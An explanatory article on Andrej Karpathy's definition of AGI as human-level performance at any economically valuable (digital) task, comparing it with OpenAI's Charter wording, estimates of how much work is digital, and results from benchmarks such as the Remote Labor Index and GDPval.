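# Andrej Karpathy's definition of AGI: human-level performance at economically valuable digital work

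## What Karpathy said and what he meant by it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of things people can do. Researchers and companies disagree about exactly what a system must achieve to count as AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, sticks to one of the older definitions, that AGI is a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

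Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and ran AI at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022. Since May 2026 he has worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gave his definition in October 2025, when he was working independently, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

The definition is about tasks, which are single pieces of work with a result, such as checking a scan for a tumour. A job combines many tasks and ties them together through context, responsibility and dealings with people. Karpathy illustrated the difference with radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that radiologists would disappear. Computer vision did become very good at recognising what radiologists look for, but the profession is growing because the job is messy and much of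 it, such as dealing with patients, involves more than reading scans.

### The definition and the concession

A little over an hour into the interview, Patel asked what the vertical axis should measure on a chart of progress towards AGI. He said some people had proposed level of education, with models moving from high school to college to a doctorate. Others had proposed the length of task a model can finish unaided, measured by how long it would take a human, such as a minute, an hour or a week. Karpathy disliked the education scale and was tempted to reject the whole question. He regards AI as an extension of computing, and he thought it would be a little funny to ask for a single axis along which computing has advanced since the 1970s.

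He then gave his definition as a second answer. When OpenAI started, he said, AGI meant a system you could go to for "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He was happy with that at the time and has "stuck to that definition forever", while others made up new ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter words the definition differently. The original definition, as Karpathy recalled it, covered any task a human can do, including physical ones such as lifting things.

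Under the word "any" in the full definition, a system is not AGI if it does badly at even one kind of paid work that people do well. Karpathy did not specify whose performance counts as "human performance", and a system as good as an average bookkeeper is a long way from one as good as the best tax lawyer. The definition has no condition about how the system works inside or whether it understands anything. It probably includes invention, judging by a later exchange about superintelligence. Patel objected that automation covers only what humans can already do, and Karpathy replied that inventing new things is something people do.

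Karpathy introduced the digital definition by describing what other people do. He said the first concession people make "all the time" is to leave out everything physical and talk only about digital knowledge work, meaning paid work that a person could do entirely through a computer, for example from home. He called this "a pretty major concession compared to the original definition". He added that AI obviously can't lift things, "but we'll take it".

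Karpathy accepted the digital definition because the amount of work it covers is still very large, worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone by his own rough guess. He did not propose it as an improvement on the full definition or argue that it captures general intelligence any better. Any system that met the full definition would also meet the digital one, but not the reverse, so a company that announced AGI on the digital definition would be announcing something smaller than what Karpathy says OpenAI set out to build. He still expects increasingly autonomous systems to do much of the digital work and, some time later, the physical work as well.

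Karpathy said he would look at "to what extent" the definition is true, which turns a yes-or-no threshold into a matter of degree and roughly supplies the axis Patel had wanted. By that standard, he did not think AI had made "a huge dent yet" as of October 2025. His examples were radiologists and call-centre staff, who work largely with screens and conversations, so his assessment was not simply based on AI's inability to do physical work.

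However, this answer shifts from what a system *can* do, which is the subject of the definition, to the dent it has made in the economy. Firms can leave capable software unused for years. Karpathy saw at least part of the difficulty when he said that society will rearrange jobs around whichever tasks turn out to be automatable. The number of jobs that disappear is therefore a poor measure of what the machines can do.

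### An accountant rather than a game player

Karpathy was interested in office work long before the concession. In OpenAI's early years, the field favored reinforcement learning on games, in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Systems that learned Atari games around 2013 had started the trend. Karpathy now calls it a misstep and says he doubted even then that games would lead to AGI. He wanted "something like an accountant", and he could not see how games would produce one.

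Karpathy's own project at OpenAI was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It was part of Universe, an effort to train agents on ordinary software. *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises an undated talk in which he described the project, called World of Bits. He worked on it with Tim Shi and Jim Fan, and the agents were meant to do useful errands, such as booking a flight or ordering food, on very simple pages.

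It failed because, according to Karpathy, the rewards were too sparse. An agent that starts from nothing presses keys and clicks at random, and it gets a reward only if it happens to complete the booking. Suppose the booking takes ten correct actions in a row, with twenty possible actions at each step. Random clicking would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, and the agent would have nothing to learn from until then. It had no prior knowledge of what a web page is or what a date field is for. Large language models later gained that knowledge by training on internet text, and developers now build computer-using agents on top of them. In the talk that Wallstreetcn summarises, Karpathy said the right course in 2016 would have been to forget about agents and work on language models.

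When Karpathy says "we'll take it" about digital knowledge work, he is settling for the part of AGI that he had tried to build about nine years before, when it was too early.

### What was missing in October 2025

An agent, in the usual sense, is an AI system that carries out a piece of work over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Karpathy used a stricter definition, telling Patel to think of an agent almost as an employee or an intern, and to ask when one would prefer to give that person's work to Claude or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" only the day before he found Karpathy saying that agents would take a decade. Willison noticed that Karpathy was not using the definition he himself prefers, and much of their disagreement is about what the word means.

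Karpathy said that the agents of October 2025 "just don't work" when measured against an intern, although he used them daily and found them extremely impressive. In his view, they were not intelligent enough, they were not multimodal enough (they handled material other than text badly), and they could not properly operate a computer. They also lacked continual learning, so a user could not tell them something and expect them to remember it.

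That last fault follows from where a language model keeps information. Training compresses a vast amount of text into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and Karpathy calls the result a hazy recollection. The text the model is currently handling, called its context window, is far more accessible, and he compares it to working memory. Patel gave figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). Its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per training token, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token in the context window, some 35 million times as much. A new employee turns the first month's instructions into lasting habits, but a model of this kind keeps them only in the context window, and its weights don't change.

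Karpathy criticises models' intelligence for a similar reason. He thinks they rely too heavily on what they have memorised, and that agents do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to isolate a "cognitive core" that keeps the problem-solving ability without much of the knowledge.

Drawing on his years at Tesla, he also described reliability as an obstacle. *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, a biographical blog series, recounts his idea of a "march of nines", in which reliability rises from 90 per cent to 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. In this account, self-driving has taken ten years and is still adding nines, and agents will need as long. The arithmetic of long tasks gives the idea some support, because an employer needs nearly every run to succeed, not just the one that a demonstration requires. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and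 its errors go uncorrected, it will finish a hundred-step task correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent.

He thought all this would take about a decade, an estimate based on intuition rather than a model. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said his intuition came from some fifteen years of hearing predictions in the field and seeing how they turned out. The problems felt tractable but difficult to him, and "if I just average it out" the answer felt like a decade.

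In that exchange, the decade refers to the time needed to make agents work. The phrase "AGI is still a decade away" is the episode's title. The two claims are close, because an agent that an employer would choose over a person for any work at a computer would meet the digital definition. Karpathy did not say there whether he expected machines that can do physical work on the same schedule.

The press took Karpathy's remarks as pessimistic. Roytburg (2025), writing in Fortune, called them a sobering assessment that had sent shockwaves through the tech world. Within days Karpathy posted a clarification, saying that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at a San Francisco AI house party or on one's Twitter feed, but still quite optimistic compared with those of sceptics. If his own figure was ten years, the people at the party expected AGI in one or two. Dan Schwarz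 of the forecasting company FutureSearch quotes the main line of the post with approval, as a middle position between doomers and sceptics.

### The change of view on coding agents

Part of this picture had changed by the end of the year. According to *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a set of notes on his later posts, in November 2025 he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand, with autocomplete, and left 20 per cent to agents. In December agents wrote 80 per cent and he did the edits and touch-ups. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming, and it happened over a few weeks. He attributed it to the agents crossing "some kind of threshold of coherence".

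On 26 December, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*, 2026). He compared the new tools to an alien machine that had arrived without a manual. In the same post, he guessed that he could be ten times more powerful if he strung the available tools together properly (quoted at length in Futurum Group, *Karpathy’s Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint*). By March 2026, he was describing himself as in a "state of psychosis" over what had become possible (Ma, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, 2026).

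Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Karpathy "completely reversed his view" within two months of calling agents slop. That slightly overstates the change, because Karpathy was already a daily user in October and kept finding fault after the switch. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* lists his complaints that the models adopt wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, fail to ask when something is unclear, and write a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He says anyone whose code matters should "watch them like a hawk". An employer might say the same of an intern, which was the standard Karpathy had set.

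The reversal also came in the part of digital work where he most expected progress. He had told Patel that coding was "the perfect first thing" for language models, because code is text and programmers already have software that displays every change an agent makes. Slides, by contrast, are visual, and no standard tool shows what an agent has changed in them. The events of December are therefore strong evidence that he had misjudged the pace of progress in programming, but weaker evidence about accounting, which AGI must also be able to do under his definition.

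In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects*. He joined the pre-training team, which handles the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge and abilities. According to a welcome message that a commenter copied into dmarcos's Hacker News thread *I’ve joined Anthropic*, he is building a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research.

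His most recent long statement, in October 2026, is about who has seen what AI can do. He divided the world's population roughly into four groups: six billion people who have hardly used a language model, one to two billion who occasionally use a free chatbot, about 20 million who do serious technical work with the best public models, and perhaps 5,000 with access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) that he described thousands of agents working together for weeks on large software projects, and mathematical problems that might take the best specialists years. He noted that less than a year earlier he had been typing code character by character. He also acknowledged that managers, and people whose work depends on personal contact, may see where AI is heading and still feel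 no effect on their own jobs.

Neither InternetUA nor 凤凰网 reports that he revisited the definition of AGI in that post or gave a new date for AGI. He gave both the definition and the ten-year estimate in October 2025, and the estimate was a guess he made about two months before his own profession changed.

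## How the definition differs from the OpenAI Charter

OpenAI first published a definition of AGI in April 2018, in a short statement of principles called the Charter. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Karpathy's definition is worded similarly, but a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

Karpathy told Patel that he was recalling how people at OpenAI spoke about AGI when the organization started, more than two years before the Charter appeared. He left for Tesla in 2017. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the new Charter on 10 April 2018. Eight days later Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a congressional subcommittee that OpenAI had "recently published" it.

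### What OpenAI wrote before the Charter

OpenAI's early documents support part of his memory. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the goal OpenAI announced at its launch that December, to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. In the launch statement, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, OpenAI expected AI's limits to disappear one by one until, in the extreme case, systems "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". This wording includes Karpathy's "human performance", and "virtually every" is close to his "any". But the tasks are intellectual, and the statement sets no test of economic value.

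An early list of OpenAI's technical goals also included physical work, namely getting an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. OpenAI valued robotics partly as a testbed for learning algorithms, so this goal is not proof that anyone's definition of AGI included housework. Another goal was an agent that could perform a complex task described in ordinary language and ask questions if the task was ambiguous, which is close to Karpathy's "system you could go to". An "About" page from when OpenAI had a staff of 60 gives the mission as building safe AGI but doesn't define AGI.

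The economic part of the definition therefore rests mostly on Karpathy's recollection. The Charter gives it some indirect support, because OpenAI said it had refined the strategy in the document "over the past two years", which overlaps with his time there. He may have remembered office talk that later went into the Charter, or the Charter's phrase may have influenced his memory of that time. The general idea is older than OpenAI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI as systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

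### The two wordings compared

The largest difference is that Karpathy uses "any" where the Charter uses "most". Karpathy's wording allows no failures, while a system could be useless at almost half of all work and still count as AGI under the Charter. The Charter also doesn't define how to measure "most". It could mean most tasks, most hours worked or most wages paid, and these can give different answers because an hour of surgery costs more than an hour of filing.

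The Charter requires AGI to outperform people, while Karpathy's definition only requires it to match them. This difference may be small in practice. Software that keeps books as accurately as a bookkeeper will probably work faster and cost less, so it would outperform the bookkeeper if speed and price count as performance, which neither definition specifies.

"A system you could go to" sounds like a service that takes a task and returns a result. "Highly autonomous" means the system can also work without supervision. The two overlap, since a system that needs supervision at every step isn't doing the task at human level, but they aren't the same. In call centres, Karpathy expected an "autonomy slider" rather than instant replacement. AI would handle perhaps 80 per cent of the volume and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise about five AIs. It would be hard to call those AIs highly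 autonomous. However, OpenAI's founders may not have considered the phrase very important. When Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure for raising capital in *The OpenAI Mission*, they wrote "automated systems" instead and kept the rest of the definition.

Karpathy also refers to a single system, while the Charter refers to "systems". Under a literal reading of the Charter, a thousand specialised programs, one for each trade, could together qualify as AGI even though none of them would be general.

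The Charter's "work" is closer to a job than to a task, and doing some of a job's tasks can be very different from doing the whole job, as in radiology. If OpenAI meant whole jobs, its definition is harder to meet than a count of tasks would suggest.

Karpathy's original wording and the Charter's both include physical work. Karpathy's concession limits his definition to digital work, and the Charter has no equivalent. If purely digital work is 10 to 20 per cent of the economy, as Karpathy guessed, a system that can only use a computer could never meet the Charter's requirement to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work.

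### An economy of 100 tasks

To see where the definitions differ, suppose that an economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks. People do 40 of them at a computer and 60 with their hands.

System A matches people at all 40 digital tasks but can't do any of the 60 physical ones. It meets the digital definition but fails the full definition, which includes the physical tasks. It also fails the Charter definition, because it can do fewer than half of the 100 tasks and only equals people at those it can do.

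System B outperforms people at 70 tasks, 30 digital and 40 physical, but does badly at the other 10 digital tasks. It comfortably meets the Charter definition but fails both of Karpathy's, and would still fail them if it did badly at only one digital task.

System C equals people at all 100 tasks and exceeds them at none. It meets both the full definition and the digital one, but not the Charter's if "outperform" is read strictly. That result is odd because System C could do every task in the economy, and OpenAI probably did not mean the word so strictly.

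| System | Digital definition | Full definition | Charter definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: matches people at the 40 digital tasks only | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| B: outperforms people at 70 tasks, fails 10 digital ones | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| C: equals people at all 100, exceeds them at none | Meets | Meets | Fails, read strictly |

The digital definition is narrower than the Charter definition but stricter within its scope. It covers 40 of the 100 tasks and requires success at all of them, while the Charter covers all 100 but requires success at only 51. A robot that outperformed people at 51 physical tasks but could not use a spreadsheet would be AGI under the Charter. Software that outperformed people at every digital task would still have to do so at 11 physical tasks to qualify. A company's announcement that it had met one definition would therefore not imply that it had met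 the other.

### Which human, and in what year

Both wordings compare AI with people in general. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that this comparison could be with the best person at a task, a random person or an average of everyone. A random adult cannot remove an appendix or prepare a company's tax return, so by that standard AI could reach "human performance" at skilled work while being bad at it. Almost no employee would meet the standard set by the best person in the world.

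The definitions are about paid work, so the most sensible comparison is with a competent person who does the task for a living. Karpathy often compares agents with interns and employees, which suggests roughly the same standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appears to have had a similar person in mind. In *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler interprets Altman's AGI as a fairly smart co-worker who can learn any job, a solid performer but not a genius. Google DeepMind stated explicitly which people it was comparing AI with in its 2023 levels of AGI, which METR notes begin with systems that match unskilled people.

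The difference between matching and outperforming humans also depends on which person is used for comparison. If "human performance" means the best specialist's performance, then System C is better than every other specialist at every task, and it would meet the Charter's definition after all.

The year matters because "economically valuable" depends on prices, and automation changes prices. Most people in England once worked on the land. Machines now do that work far better than people did, but nobody would say they outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because farming has become a small part of the economy. The same could happen to office work. Suppose AI takes over 30 of the 40 digital tasks in the example and competition cuts their price to a hundredth of what it was. Their combined value falls from 30 units to 0.3, and the whole economy, if nothing else changes, is worth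 70.3. AI's share of the economy's work is then 30 per cent at the old prices but less than half of one per cent at the new ones.

Prices will change, and so will jobs, which Karpathy said society will "refactor". People would move to tasks that machines still do badly, and new such tasks would appear. If "any economically valuable task" always refers to the current year's tasks, AI could keep improving without ever qualifying as AGI.

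One solution is to choose a reference year and judge whether a system could do that year's work, whether or not any firm has bought it. An assessor would list the tasks in the paid roles of 2025, weight them by 2025 wages if the question is about "most" work, and ask whether the system could do each one as well as the people who did it then. The year has to be fairly recent, since a machine that could do all the work of 1800 would mostly be doing farm work. Whether a system could do the work is harder to observe than whether firms have adopted it, because someone has to set the tasks and compare the system's results with those of professionals.

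Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, holds that an economic definition of AGI requires evidence that AI has replaced labour. The article applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim is true under a definition based on performance, but it can't be settled under the economic ones without that evidence. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Requiring evidence of replacement is reasonable for judging whether the economy has changed, but not for judging what a system can do.

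### The objection that economic value is not intelligence

A more basic complaint is that economic value depends on markets and doesn't directly measure mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. A system that scores 100 per cent is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

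Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being intelligent. This is a strong objection to definitions based on profit, such as the one OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. It is a much weaker objection to Karpathy's definition, which is based on the range of tasks a system can do rather than the money it earns, because an iPhone can't do an accountant's work.

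The AI researcher François Chollet, whose position Fletcher and Khan summarise, makes a stronger argument. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because developers can raise performance at a known task with enough data and tuning. A model trained on every office occupation of 2025 might meet the digital definition yet be unable to learn an occupation that appears in 2027. Karpathy's complaints about memorisation show that he shares this worry, but his definition does not rule out such a model.

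Conversely, a very able, well-educated adult could score close to 100 per cent on the cognitive scale but would fall far short of the digital definition, because nobody is a competent tax lawyer, translator and chip designer at once. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, which they call a "superhuman aggregate". Karpathy's definition sounds like a description of human-level AI, but the word "any" requires something very like that aggregate, at least for paid work, which no single person could match.

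The two approaches differ most sharply over workarounds. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting large amounts of material into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give no credit for it under long-term memory. Karpathy's definition allows it as long as the resulting work is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that the workaround would ultimately fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In October 2026, Karpathy described agents working together for weeks on large software projects, which is evidence against that claim, at least in programming, unless those agents had gained real long-term memory by then.

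The main reply to the cognitive objection is that people care about AGI largely because of how it would affect work. A score of 57 per cent is of little use to a clerk deciding whether to retrain, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that makes human labour obsolete by doing almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is close to the full definition plus a condition on price. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of two useful concepts should be called AGI.

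But AI can also have important effects beyond work. The same paper describes AI that could engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid, and notes that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Either system would be alarming even if nobody lost a job, and an economic definition could miss both.

### OpenAI's later wordings

OpenAI has moved away from defining AGI by work. In a statement written after the release of ChatGPT, it described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This description omits autonomy, economic value and the word "most", and "generally" could mean either "in every subject" or "on the whole". The wording is closer to OpenAI's 2015 launch statement than to the Charter. The Charter definition remained in use, however. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) still quoted it as the company's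 definition.

AGI is less prominent in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, than in the Charter. The abbreviation appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in the new document, once in the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". Altman does not define it. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online saw a shift of emphasis from future AGI to present questions of power and prosperity. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, and an event page from the same month describes OpenAI as still governed by its nonprofit and "its original charter".

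In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Reporters then had to choose their own definition. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the Charter's, while *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used "generally smarter than humans". Brockman had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another remark in which he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

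Brockman had been more concrete in a podcast interview before the launch. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes his forecast that AGI would come within a couple of years and would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than at others, but able to do almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer". This is nearly Karpathy's digital definition, except that "almost" would allow a system that still failed at a few kinds of office work to count as AGI.

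## Digital knowledge work: its size and how much AI can do

Karpathy guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely digital work, though he told Patel he didn't know the numbers. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so his guess amounts to $3 trillion to $6 trillion, in line with the "few trillion dollars" he mentioned. Better estimates exist, but they differ widely because they measure different things.

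### How much work is digital

Karpathy's test for digital work was whether someone could do it from home. Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) applied almost the same test to the whole US labour market early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It estimated that 37 per cent of US jobs could be done entirely at home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages.

They started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations partly through surveys. They ruled out any occupation if the answers showed that it required daily work outdoors or that operating vehicles or machinery was very important to it. They counted every remaining occupation as possible at home, then added up the people employed in each. As a check, both economists classified the occupations by their own judgment, and the results were very similar.

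This method removes only the occupations with an obvious obstacle to working from home, so Dingel and Neiman describe 37 per cent as an upper bound. They classed 98 per cent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which was sensible while schools were teaching remotely but is doubtful in normal times. Reclassifying the teachers would lower the estimate by about five percentage points. The wage figure of 46 per cent assumes that people in every occupation work the same hours. It is probably too low, because part-time work is common in shops and restaurants, where few people can work from home.

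Karpathy was guessing a share of the economy, which neither figure measures. National income includes profits, rent and interest as well as pay. If employees' pay is about half of national income, 46 per cent of pay is about 23 per cent of national income, slightly above Karpathy's range. Leaving out the teachers would lower it to about 20 per cent, if they earn roughly average wages.

This calculation is crude. Official figures for employees' pay usually include benefits such as health insurance, while wage figures don't, and neither covers the self-employed. More importantly, the calculation counts none of the profits that digital workers help to produce. If profits arose in proportion to wages, digital work would account for 46 per cent of income rather than 23. Dingel and Neiman warn against converting their figures into output, because jobs that people can do at home often depend on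 jobs that they can't, as a stock planner's job depends on people loading lorries.

The share of wages is probably the better measure for Karpathy's definition, because it compares digital work with other work rather than with the rent on buildings. By that measure his guess was much too low, and the concession he called "pretty major" removes less work from the definition than he thought. But 46 per cent is still less than half, so a system that could do only digital work would fail the Charter definition.

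In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that knowledge work makes up about 75 per cent of all economic value, more than triple Karpathy's guess. Mowshowitz started with figures generated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which put pure knowledge work at 30 to 35 per cent of work and pure manual work at 12 to 17 per cent, with the rest mixed. Mowshowitz counted half of the mixed work as knowledge work, bringing the total to about 60 per cent of tasks, and assumed that these tasks were worth twice as much as the others. If 60 tasks are worth two units each and 40 are worth one, knowledge work accounts for 120 of the 160 units, or 75 per cent.

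The only published figure behind this is from the consultancy McKinsey, which classed 31 per cent of US workers as knowledge workers in 2010. The assumption of double value is also generous, since Dingel and Neiman's figures imply that jobs people can do at home pay about 1.45 times as much as other jobs. At that ratio, McKinsey's 31 per cent of workers would earn about 39 per cent of wages. "Knowledge work" also includes work that isn't done through a computer, such as a doctor examining a patient.

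Mowshowitz is right about the digital work inside jobs that are not digital overall, which Dingel and Neiman's method misses. A nurse who spends two hours a day on records can't do the job from home, so the 37 per cent excludes those two hours. The digital definition is about tasks, so it would include them.

### The jobs Karpathy said he would watch

Karpathy suggested call centres as an early place to look for automation. The work is purely digital, and the calls are similar to one another. Each takes perhaps ten minutes or somewhat longer and ends with a change to a few database entries. The employee deals with one customer and one database, and needs to know little about the rest of the company. Radiology has almost none of these features, which is why good image recognition did not eliminate the job.

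Under the arrangement Karpathy expected in call centres, AI would take 80 per cent of the volume, but many jobs would remain. If a centre employs 100 people and each AI handles as many calls as one person, the remaining calls would need 20 people, and supervising the 80 AIs in teams of five would need another 16. The centre would employ 36 people, or fewer if the same staff did both jobs. It would need more if people were left with the longer, harder calls, which seems likely.

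Karpathy had no inside information about call centres and said he would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because companies that replaced staff might later rehire some of them. Patel replied that there was already evidence of this among companies adopting AI. A company might rehire because the AI handled calls badly, but it might also rehire because cheaper service attracted more calls, which would not count against the AI's ability.

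Pay is just as hard to interpret. Patel speculated that when AI does 99 per cent of a job, the person who does the last 1 per cent becomes a bottleneck and can earn much more, until AI learns that part too and the wage collapses. He compared this to early self-driving taxis, which still needed a trained person in the front seat. Karpathy did not think this was happening in radiology. thezvi replied that wages would rise only if qualified people were scarce, as radiologists are, and that most call-centre staff are easier to replace. Radiologists could therefore be highly paid whether AI is very good or fairly poor at their work. Testing AI directly on samples of paid work avoids this problem.

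### Freelance projects

The most demanding broad test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from work that freelancers had already done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in fields including product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

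An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority judge the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators' separate judgments agreed 94 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all the AI's results failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to drop as AI work improved.

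In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the total. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value. Many of the agents' failures were basic. About 18 per cent of results had corrupted or unusable files and 36 per cent were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple code for displaying data. These results support what Karpathy said about agents that month.

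By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement probably came from a better set-up. The agents now had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median price of a human freelancer. The result still counts under Karpathy's definition, which sets no condition on cost or method.

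Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's rate as 41.3 per cent in November 2026, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The best result had risen from six projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

The remaining failures can be hard to spot. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional standard. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator who didn't open the model would miss this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from the humans.

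### Office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval test, also from autumn 2025, made AI look far more capable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers nine large sectors of the US economy and, in each, the five or so mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital. Together, the 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of US output, although some of that pay is for work away from the computer.

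Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For a subset of 220, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie a little more than half of such comparisons, so Claude Opus 4.1 was close to parity with the professionals on the tasks tested.

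The same generation of AI scored nearly 50 per cent on GDPval and under 3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and slides, which are closer to what language models learn from, while a large part of the Remote Labor Index is visual or audio work that an agent must inspect in specialised software. GDPval tasks are also shorter, with a median of five hours in the graded subset, and many are single steps in a larger job, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that must be complete before the client will pay.

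GDPval also gives the AI unusually clear instructions, whereas employees often have to work out for themselves what their manager wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to figure out the context. But when experts re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated roughly 3 per cent of the losses as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

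Results also differ on whether longer tasks are harder for AI. In GDPval, AI did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and steadily worse as they got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall with length. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours. These results are a problem for the proposal Patel described to Karpathy, which was to measure progress towards AGI by the length of task a model can finish. That measure may work for programming, but it does not work for digital work in general.

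### Why no test can establish "any task"

A high score on either test would not satisfy Karpathy's definition, because both leave out important parts of digital work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. It excludes work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. It also excludes back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily check in a web browser, so it probably understates AI's ability in software. GDPval leaves out tasks that require proprietary software, confidential personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people, which makes up most of call-centre work.

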